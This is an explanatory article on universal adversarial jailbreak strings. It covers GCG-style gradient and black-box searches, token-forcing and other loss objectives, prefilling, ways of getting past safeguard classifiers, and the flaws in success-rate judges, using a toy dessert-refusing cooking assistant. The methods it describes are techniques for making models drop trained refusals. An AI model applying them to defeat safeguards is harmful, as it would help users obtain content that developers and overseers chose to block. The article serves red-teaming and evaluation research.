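# Universal adversarial jailbreak strings: white-box and black-box search against language models

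## What a universal jailbreak string is and what an attacker can see

A jailbreak is any input that gets an AI model past its restrictions. A universal jailbreak string is a fixed piece of text that gets a chat model to answer many different requests it would otherwise refuse. The user pastes the string before or after a request. The strings usually look like gibberish because a program finds them by trial and error, keeping whatever makes the model more likely to answer, regardless of meaning. Once a string has been found, people who couldn't have found it themselves can copy it and attach it to their own requests.

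### Where the string goes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

A chat service wraps the user's words in a longer text, the chat template, before the model reads them. Take a toy cooking assistant whose developer wants it to refuse dessert recipes. A user asks for custard and adds the made-up string "blick dorp wug". The model then receives, in this order:

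1. the developer's instructions, or system prompt: "Help with cooking, but give no dessert recipes";
2. a marker that opens the user's turn;
3. the request: "How do I make custard?";
4. the adversarial string: "blick dorp wug";
5. a marker that opens the model's turn, after which the model begins to write.

The user controls only the request and the adversarial string, which is a token sequence that a search has found and an attacker adds to the request. The string is a suffix if it follows the request and a prefix if it precedes it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used suffixes, and their search left the request unchanged. A suffix comes immediately before the marker that opens the model's turn, and Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced most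 of the suffix's effect to that position.

Nothing in the template forces a refusal. Refusal comes mostly from fine-tuning, a further round of training in which developers make "I can't help with that" the likely continuation after certain kinds of request. Other tokens in the input can still change the probability of a refusal, which is how an adversarial string works.

Some services add a second barrier called a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the AI company Anthropic in which one classifier reads the incoming request and another scores the answer token by token as the model writes it. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Attackers responded by having the model write in code words that look innocent on their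 own, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. An adversarial string that overcomes the trained refusal of a bare model on a researcher's own machine can therefore still fail on a service that puts classifiers around the same model.

### What universality measures

Universality is the share of different requests on which one fixed string works, on a given model. Write $M$ for the model with its chat template, $s$ for the string, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for a set of test requests. Let the judge $J$ (a rule, a model or a person) return 1 if the answer counts as a success and 0 if it does not. Then

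$$U(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J\big(x_i,\, M(x_i + s)\big)$$

where $x_i + s$ is the request with the string attached. If "blick dorp wug" gets the cooking assistant to hand over seven of ten dessert recipes, its universality on that assistant is 0.7. The figure belongs to the model, the requests and the judge as much as to the string, and it can move when any of them changes. The test requests should also be held-out prompts, ones that the search never used. Otherwise the score may only reflect that the search fitted its own training prompts.

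Universality is a matter of degree. Ben-Tov and colleagues produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimising each for a single request. They then tried every suffix on 741 requests, nearly 900,000 prompts in all. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%, even though the search did not select for generality. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests together and tested it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023. The two papers' success rates are not directly comparable because the models, requests and judges all differ. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the task as a success, while Ben-Tov and colleagues graded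 the quality of the answer.

Universality is separate from transfer, which means that a string found on one model also works on another. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, using "universal" for attacks that work across a range of separate queries and "transferable" for attacks that work on models beyond the one on which they were found. The two are easy to confuse, partly because early work on images used "universal" for both. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) described their image patterns as "doubly universal" because they worked across pictures and across networks.

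Many prominent results on defences use "universal jailbreak" in a looser sense. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific answers. Their examples include "Do Anything Now", a well-known role-play prompt. Under this definition a person may rewrite the prompt for every question, as long as the technique stays the same, but the answers must meet a much higher standard. Sharma and colleagues offered rewards to 405 participants for a single approach that would answer ten questions, and they reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak. When they required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best attempt answered six of the ten. A fixed string with a universality of 60% would be among the strongest in the Gemma2 experiment, so a report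 that no universal jailbreak was found does not rule out strings that would count as strong there.

### Three cases

A string that works on 30% of requests has a universality of 0.3, and whether to call it "universal" is a matter of convention. The definition by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues requires success on at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs and lets the experimenter choose the threshold. A 30% string fails if the threshold is "most", but it is still a real finding because an attacker with a list of requests can get answers to nearly a third of them without searching for another string. If the 30% figure comes from 30 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 22% and 40%. The model may also answer some requests without any string, so only the increase above that baseline is due to the string. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the March 2023 version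 of GPT-4 complied with 8% of requests when no string was added.

A string that works on one request across ten models transfers very well for that request, but its universality has not been measured. The string may work only with the wording of that one request, and the only way to find out is to test it on other requests.

Whether a role-play template with a blank for the request counts as a universal jailbreak string depends on how the attacker uses it. If the attacker inserts each request word for word, the text before the blank acts as a prefix and the text after it as a suffix, and the formula above applies unchanged. The template then differs from an adversarial string only in that a person wrote it instead of a search finding it. If the attacker adjusts the story to suit each request, there is no fixed text to measure, and the template is a universal jailbreak only in the looser sense.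 *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) groups role-play and encryption together as "template-based" attacks, but encryption fits the definition less well because it changes the request itself by a fixed rule, whereas an adversarial string leaves the request as it was.

### What one query returns

An attacker searches for a string by trying a candidate, observing the result and changing the candidate. The kinds of search that are possible depend on how much the attacker can observe. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute gradients, which estimate how swapping any one token would change the result. Without the weights, the attacker has to query the model and learn from its responses, and some systems return much more information than others.

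"Black-box" usually describes any attack with less than full access to the model, but the term is too broad. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses it for an attacker who sees only text. *TASO* (2025) uses it for one who also receives log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely tokens. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls that same attacker "gray-box", a term that NIST uses for partial knowledge of a system, such as its architecture without its parameters. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore come from searches that had very different information. In *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, Hogan and Kailkhura (2018) sorted attacks on image classifiers more clearly, by what a query returns, and their method also applies to language models.

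| Access | What one query returns | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The probability of every possible next token, all internal activations and, with a further computation, gradients | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama or DeepSeek families; for a closed model, its developer |
| Score-based | A number, such as a probability, usually alongside the written answer | Customers of programming interfaces that expose such numbers |
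| Text-only | The written answer | Anyone with an account on a chat service |
| Binary feedback | One bit, such as flagged or not flagged | Anyone who probes a safeguard classifier from outside |

Score-based access is the least stable kind in the table, because a provider can stop returning scores at any time. In November 2025, *TASO* described OpenAI's interface as returning log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. Anyone who has already downloaded an open model's weights keeps white-box access permanently.

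An attacker can have several levels of access at once. *DoubtProbe* (2026) assumes a user who can submit any text to a guarded system and see the final outcome, including the answer if the request passes, but cannot see the classifier's internals. This user has text-only access to the model and nearly binary feedback from the classifier. The same user may also have an open model, called a surrogate model, and run a gradient-based search on that instead, hoping the result transfers to the guarded system.

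More access never hurts the attacker, who can always ignore the extra information. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* concentrates on the text-only case because a technique that works there also works for attackers with more access. NIST's reason for white-box testing is to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. Both reasons seem right, since a white-box result shows that a weakness exists and a text-only result shows that an ordinary customer could reach it.

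All of this concerns the search for a string. Using a finished one requires only the ability to type it into the model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) made this point about text models well before chatbots were common. One person with the weights and some time can find a string, and anyone can then share it.

### From images to chat models

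The idea began with image classifiers. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single faint pattern of pixel changes that would make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph. They went through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest further change that did, then shrank the total back to a size that people would hardly notice. With 10,000 training images, the patterns for two of the networks fooled them on more than 90% of 50,000 new images. A pattern made from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the data's 1,000 categories, fooled another network, GoogLeNet, on over 30% of new images. Two years later Hogan and Kailkhura found universal patterns for a small image classifier using only its output labels, without scores or gradients.

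Text is harder to search than images because an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't make tiny changes like brightening a pixel slightly. Even a short added word is plainly visible, so experimenters limit the number of tokens instead of how noticeable the change is.

Wallace and colleagues used gradients to guess which swaps would help and averaged the effect over batches of inputs, so the resulting "trigger" did not depend on any single input. Adding three unrelated words to the front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word led a model to label 99.43% of the true cases as contradictions. The researchers also valued the triggers for diagnosing models, because a word that misleads a model on nearly every input points to a general pattern in its behavior.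 In the sentence test, the effective words matched known biases in the training data.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) then used a variant of the same search to find out what language models had already learned, rather than to attack them. It looked for trigger tokens, shared across all inputs, that would make a model give the correct answer without fine-tuning. With such tokens, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand, though the best prompts made no sense to a human reader.

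At first, some researchers reported that they could not use this kind of search to produce reliable attacks on chat models with trained refusal. Zou and colleagues succeeded in 2023 with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a close relative of AutoPrompt that considers swaps at every position of the string in each step instead of at just one. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same 25 training prompts, GCG produced a suffix that worked on 84% of the held-out requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Because chatbots have no wrong label to target, as classifiers do, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request.

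## What the search minimises and how success is counted

GCG chooses among candidate strings by comparing a number for each, so it needs a number that improves as the string gets better. The obvious choice is the probability that the model complies. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, wrote this ideal objective down:

$$\min_{s}\; -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid x+s)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s$ is the string and $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the set of every answer that a judge would accept. This set is too large to compute the sum in practice, since changing one word in an acceptable answer usually gives another acceptable answer. An attacker could instead sample one answer and have a judge mark it, but early in a search nearly every mark would be zero, so a string that raised the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand would look no better.

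Searches therefore minimise a proxy. Zou and colleagues decided against maximising the probability of one complete answer, because a request has many acceptable answers and the model may be more likely to produce one of the others. They also wanted a string that works on many requests, and a complete answer fits only one. So they targeted only the opening of the answer, where the model agrees to the request.

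### The token-forcing loss

The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen target text. For a target of $H$ tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_H$,

$$L(s) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x+s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x+s,\; t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each term treats the earlier target tokens as already written, so one pass through the model gives all $H$ probabilities without generating an answer. With several training prompts, the search averages this loss over them.

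For the cooking assistant that refuses dessert recipes, the target could be the four tokens "Sure", ",", "here" and "is". If each has probability 0.5 given the tokens before it, the whole opening has probability $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.0625 = 2.77$. If a better string raises each probability to 0.9, the probability of the opening rises to 0.66 and the loss falls to 0.42.

Two strings with the same loss can behave differently. Suppose another string gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0625 and makes the other three tokens certain. The product is still 0.0625 and the loss 2.77. But many experiments have the model always write its most probable token, which here is probably the start of a refusal. *Don't Say No* (2024) calls this problem "token shift" and gives it as the main reason GCG fails. In a pilot run of 500 search steps, with 50 suffixes sampled every 25 steps, the suffix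 with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest success rate.

The loss on the first token matters most, but a target of only one token would be too easy to satisfy. Zou and colleagues point out that a string amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" likely. Their target guards against this by restating the request, which ties the opening to the question. *FLRT* (2024) describes a remaining shortcut, in which the search tends to find strings that contain part of the target and the model then copies that part.

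### From a compliant opening to a compliant answer

The case for minimising this loss has three steps:

1. A string with a low loss makes the model likely to begin with the target opening.
2. A model that has begun with the target opening is likely to go on and answer the request.
3. So lowering the loss raises the share of requests that the model answers.

Step 1 is true almost by definition, apart from the problem with the first token. Step 2 is a claim about how developers trained a particular model. It can be tested without an adversarial string or a search by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the answer into the model's turn and letting the model continue.

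Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the opening tokens of actual harmful answers. Five tokens produced a harmful continuation 42% of the time, and forty tokens did so 57% of the time. They traced this to safety training, which had changed the base model's token probabilities mostly at the first few positions of an answer. Conversely, making the base model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2%.

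The same team then showed that fine-tuning can stop step 2 from being true. They fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. Afterwards, prefilling worked only 3–5% of the time, and GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 19% on the requests that Zou and colleagues had used. Most developers do not seem to have fixed this weakness. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) again found that success rose with the length of the prefilled text, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found no open-weight model that was fully robust to prefilling, even among the latest ones.

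Step 3 does much worse. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual "Sure, here is" target on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, then labelled all 800 answers by hand, counting an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Strings with a lower loss produced fewer outright refusals but more empty or unfaithful answers. In the cooking example, the assistant might write "Sure, here is how to make custard" and stop, or offer a joke recipe that begins with planting custard seeds. The failure rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses. Prefilling the target, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, removed the refusals but did not raise the success rate much.

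These results don't necessarily contradict Qi and colleagues, because the two teams forced different text and judged the answers differently. Qi and colleagues forced the opening of a real harmful answer, which already contains some of the content, whereas "Sure, here is" commits the model to very little. They also had GPT-4 decide whether an answer was harmful, a looser test than whether it was complete and realistic. So step 2 seems to hold for some openings on some models, and "Sure, here is" was a poor choice for the newer ones.

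A model can open with agreement and then refuse. *FLRT* reports that Llama-2 and Phi-3 often did this, so an attack could fail even with a loss near zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues saw it often enough in Gemma2-2B to give such answers their own category.

More subtly, a string could stop the request from influencing the model's output. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributes to the model's internal state just before the answer begins. With a successful GCG suffix, nearly all of the contribution in some layers came from the suffix and almost none from the request. The model could still answer the request, because every token it writes afterwards can draw on the request directly. If the request had stopped influencing the output, a target that restates it would become unlikely and the loss would rise. With a bare "Sure, here is" as the target, the loss could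 stay low because those words don't depend on what was requested.

The same study found that prefilling worked better with GCG suffixes than alone. Prefilling already supplies the opening, so the suffixes must do something that the token-forcing loss does not measure. A low loss is therefore not enough for success, and it does not fully explain why successful strings work.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the target text was at fault and kept the general approach. Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here", so a search that insists on "Sure" spends much of its effort on an unnatural word. They chose openings that the model found likely and that led to full answers when prefilled. On Llama-3 this raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70% by their strict standard. They also allowed several targets at once by adding up the probabilities inside the logarithm:

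$$L(s) = -\log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p(t \mid x+s)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of acceptable openings. If "Sure, here is" has a probability of 0.0625 and "Here is a" has 0.25, the loss is $-\ln 0.3125 = 1.16$, lower than for either opening alone. The search is then free to pursue whichever opening comes more easily.

### Other things to minimise

A search can also try to make refusal less likely instead of making agreement more likely. The simplest version penalises a list of refusal phrases. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an attempt at this on Llama-2 in which the model kept refusing, but in mock-Shakespearean English. The loss was low because the listed phrases had become unlikely, even though the model still hadn't helped.

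With white-box access, the search can target the refusal signal inside the model. In many chat models, internal activations differ along a consistent direction between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The IRIS study searches for a string that shrinks the activations along that direction, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* builds a defence around the same direction. The search objective doesn't depend on any particular wording, but a model that has stopped refusing may still not give a useful answer.

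The search can also maximise similarity to a target text. *FLRT* uses a copy of the model that has lost its trained refusal. The copy writes an answer, and the search looks for a string that makes the original model's token probabilities match the copy's along that answer. This target is longer than a stock opening and close to the model's own style, so agreeing without answering is no longer enough. An attacker who sees only text can compare the meaning of the answer with that of a target text, as *Open Sesame* does with embeddings. Both methods still have a weaker form of the problem with targeting one complete answer, since a good answer may not resemble the chosen text.

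A judge's grade comes closest to the ideal objective. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, samples answers during the search, has a judge grade them and steers towards higher grades. However, the search may find answers that fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. The judge JailJudge scored 0.64 on answers from ordinary GCG and 0.48 on answers from GCG-REINFORCE. This is consistent with the search fooling the judge, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one judge and one model's answers.

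### Judges

The oldest automatic judge is refusal-phrase matching, which counts an answer as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reprints the list from Zou and colleagues' experiments, which includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but also "Hello!" and "illegal". Nonsense therefore counts as a success if it contains none of these phrases, and a full answer counts as a refusal if it mentions that something is illegal in some countries.

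Meade and colleagues found the list too brittle and instead used Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta that labels an answer as harmful or harmless. This is better, but it doesn't quite measure whether the answer helps with a harmful request. An answer can contain ugly language without helping anyone, and a helpful answer can be calm and neutral. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports that Llama Guard missed many successes that a second judge caught. A judge also needs enough of the answer to label it correctly. Meade and colleagues stopped each answer at 64 tokens, so an answer that began by complying and would later have turned into a refusal could have been counted as a success.

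Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge around usefulness. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, which the formula rescales to between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

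Suppose the cooking assistant gives a custard recipe rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0.75 and 0.5, so the score is 0.625. A refusal scores 0 however well written it is. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate these scores, and many attack papers use this fine-tuned classifier.

To calculate a success rate, each team has to choose a cut-off score for what counts as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 0.5. Zhu and colleagues used 0.6, which agreed best with their own labels. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 0.65, but they called only scores up to 0.35 failures and treated the scores between as borderline. The custard recipe would count as a success under the first two cut-offs and as borderline under the third, so a reported "StrongREJECT success" is hard to interpret without the cut-off.

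To compare judges, Souly and colleagues had five people score each of 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1 and took the median as the human score. In the table below, bias is the judge's average score minus the average human score, and error is the average absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score for each answer.

| Judge | What it looks for | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
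| Refusal-phrase matching | Absence of listed phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Harmful content | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | An instance of the requested behaviour | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned classifier | Specific and convincing help | −0.023 | 0.084 |
| StrongREJECT, written rubric | Specific and convincing help | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Phrase matching overstated success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 against the human ranking. This is partly because jailbreaks can lower the quality of the answers they elicit. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that was not trained to refuse and would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, which a check for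 refusal alone does not detect.

### How far judge errors move the results

Recent audits disagree about how good the better judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the set that included refusals, StrongREJECT's rubric version matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each part, did best at 92.3%. The JADES team also built that set, which is a reason for some caution about its lead, but JADES came first on the other set too.

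*A Coin Flip for Safety* reported much worse performance, using 6,642 human labels. Four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and a later version of Llama Guard, did only slightly better than chance. Most of the difference probably comes from which answers were tested. People labelled only answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier had already scored above 0.5, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals, and the main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. A judge that is good at recognising refusals can therefore do well on Mu's first set and badly on this test. Mu's second set, which also left out refusals, supports this explanation. On that set, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it labelled as successes were failures.

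The coin-flip result therefore applies to hard cases and doesn't mean that judges guess on a typical batch of answers. It also doesn't establish how often StrongREJECT itself is wrong. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but those percentages are the wrong way round for the counts. Either the counts or the percentages must be wrong, and the two possibilities imply very different error rates.

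Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that connects judge errors to the reported ASR. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then, on average,

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

When real successes are rare, false positives make up most of the measured success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses a panel of judges that passes 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flags 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. At those rates, an attack that truly works 10% of the time would appear to work $0.836 \times 0.1 + 0.379 \times 0.9 = 42\%$ of the time. The panel is designed to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer hazards, and the paper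 warns against reading its absolute rates as precise. Existing judges inflated the success rate of GCG on Gemma-2 by about as much, giving nearly 40% where Zhu and colleagues' hand labels gave 10%.

The judge's two error rates are not the same everywhere, so comparisons between models can be misleading, and solving the formula for $\alpha$ with a single pair of rates won't reliably correct them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. The researchers also suspect that gibberish strings cause more confused answers than other jailbreaks do, which would give adversarial strings more false successes. A research team should therefore check its judge by hand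 on answers from each model and each attack.

### One string, several strings and no string

To exclude requests that a model answers even without the string, Meade and colleagues report ΔASR, which is the ASR with the string minus the ASR without it. If a string raises the share of dessert requests that the cooking assistant answers from 20% to 70%, ΔASR is 50 points. The correction can be large, since Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 8% of requests in one of their test sets and 35% in another with no attack.

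They also set negative changes to zero. This is harmless when a string works well, but it can mislead when strings do nothing. Suppose three useless strings change the rate by −6, 0 and +6 points by chance. The true average is 0, but replacing the −6 with zero raises it to 2 points.

The success rate also depends on how many strings are tried on each request. Suppose that, out of ten dessert requests, one string works on requests 1 to 4 and another works on requests 4 to 7. Each string has a universality of 0.4, but trying both succeeds on seven requests, so the pair scores 70%. The combined rate is never lower than the best string's rate, and it grows fastest when the strings succeed on different requests.

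Zou and colleagues reported success rates for both single strings and a set of strings against the 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Their best short suffix worked on 47.4% of 388 requests. Joining three suffixes into one long fixed string raised the rate to 79.6%. Counting a request as answered if any of four strings worked raised it to 86.6%. This last figure fairly measures what an attacker with all four strings could do, but it does not show how universal any one of them is.

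Repeated sampling has the same effect without a second string, because a model that chooses its words partly at random may refuse once and comply the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 98% for $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier comparison had given a rival method that many tries per request. That comparison reported 89% success for the rival and 31% for GCG, but GCG had only one try per request, so the results can't establish which method was better.

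They also sent 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without an adversarial string, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak on the same model. Some of that 83% comes from weak test requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has little reason to refuse. Even so, the success rate of a string tested with 50 tries per request should be compared with a baseline that allows the same number.

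More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, 50 failed answers to one request will produce at least one false success 39% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar pattern with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judged successes that people confirmed.

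## Averaging the loss over sampled prompts

The token-forcing loss measures how well a string works on one request. A universal string has to work on many, so the search needs one number that covers them all. Let $D$ be the distribution of requests that matter to the attacker, and let $L(x,s)$ be the token-forcing loss of string $s$ on request $x$, with a target opening written for that request. The true objective is the expected loss over $D$:

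$$\bar{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(x,s)\big]$$

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, define the goal of a universal attack this way. Nobody can list every request in $D$, so a search takes a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and minimises the mean loss over it:

$$\hat{L}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i,s)$$

If the requests are sampled at random from $D$, the sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the mean loss over $D$ for any string chosen without looking at the sample. A search does not meet this condition, because it keeps the string that scores best on the sample.

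In most published experiments, $D$ is AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) point out in *Sockpuppetting* that its entries follow a formula. Each one tells the model to do something with a noun, and each target opening is "Sure, here's" followed by that noun. Good results on held-out AdvBench requests therefore show only that a string works on more requests of the same form, not that it works on anything a user might type.

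### Choosing the prompts

The simplest method uses the same training prompts at every step. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis did this with 25 AdvBench requests, averaging both the losses and the gradients. Some searches sum the losses instead of averaging them, which doesn't change the choice of string as long as the number of prompts stays the same.

Another method draws a new random subset of requests for each evaluation. Lapid and colleagues put 70% of the data in a training set and tested each candidate string on 50 requests picked at random from it. *LARGO* (2025), which searches over continuous vectors and converts them into text, averages over a random batch of 10. A long search covers many more requests than any single evaluation, so no small group of requests can shape the result for long. However, the scores are noisier, since a candidate may do well simply because it was tested on easy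 requests.

Zou and colleagues added their training prompts one at a time, up to 25. The search starts with one request, minimises the summed loss over the current requests, and adds another each time it finds a string that works on all of them. They report better results this way than from optimising all the prompts from the start, probably because 25 requests may each favour a different first change to the string, whereas one request gives a consistent direction. The early steps also take less compute because they involve fewer prompts. However, one difficult request can prevent later ones from being added. If the search never finds a string that works on the first seven together, the other eighteen have no influence on the result.

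GCG uses gradients only to propose token swaps. Zou and colleagues clip each request's gradient to unit length before adding the gradients together, which keeps one request with a very steep loss from determining all the proposals. GCG then chooses among the proposed swaps using the plain sum of the losses, where one request can still outweigh the others.

### What a larger sample costs

Each extra prompt in the sample adds one query to the evaluation of every candidate. In the smallest experiments by Lapid and colleagues, a genetic search kept 10 candidate strings for 100 generations and tested each candidate on 50 prompts, for a total of $50 \times 10 \times 100 = 50{,}000$ queries. With 20 and 30 candidates, the totals were 100,000 and 150,000. Testing every candidate on the whole training set of about 364 prompts would have raised the smallest total to about 364,000.

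An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't pay for queries, but the computation still grows in proportion to the number of training prompts. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. That requires 256,000 loss evaluations for one prompt, and would require 6.4 million for 25 prompts if all of them were included from the first step.

Ben-Tov and colleagues note that optimising one string on $n$ requests takes as much compute as $n$ separate runs on one request each. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report computing times consistent with this. Averaged over three models, GCG took about 0.21 hours on an A100 for a single request and about 5.3 hours for 25 requests together, roughly 25 times as long.

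### When the lowest mean is the wrong choice

Take the cooking assistant that refuses dessert recipes, and suppose that it answers whenever the loss is below 0.7. There is a reason for choosing this number. A loss of 0.69 means that the whole target opening has a probability of one half, so each token in it has a probability of at least one half. A model that always writes its most probable token will then write the opening. Suppose the search has two candidate strings with these losses on five training prompts:

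| String | Custard | Trifle | Sorbet | Brownies | Meringue | Mean loss | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blick dorp wug" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4 |
| "tarn fip olu" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

"Blick dorp wug" gets four recipes and "tarn fip olu" gets none, but a search that minimises the mean loss discards "blick dorp wug" because "tarn fip olu" has the lower mean. If the model chose its words at random, the gap would be smaller but "blick dorp wug" would still do better. The target opening would appear 73% of the time with "blick dorp wug" and 41% of the time with "tarn fip olu".

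This happens because the loss has no upper limit. On the meringue request, the target opening has a probability of 1%, which adds 4.6 to the total, while the four near-certain successes together add 0.4. Universality counts the meringue request as one failure, however far the model is from answering it.

Capping each loss at, say, 1.5 would lower the mean for "blick dorp wug" to 0.38, and the search would keep the right string. But a capped loss stays flat until the uncapped loss falls below the cap, so the search could not detect progress on the hardest requests, which early on may be nearly all of them. Counting successes has the same problem. The one-at-a-time method compromises by minimising the summed loss but using successes to decide when to add another request.

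### How noisy the mean is

Suppose a string's losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 across requests. The standard error of the mean, the typical distance between the sample mean and the true expected loss, is then $1.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts, or 0.67 for 5 prompts and 0.21 for 50. A difference of 0.1 between two means, as in the cooking example, is far too small to rank the strings reliably with five prompts. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, and so four times as many queries.

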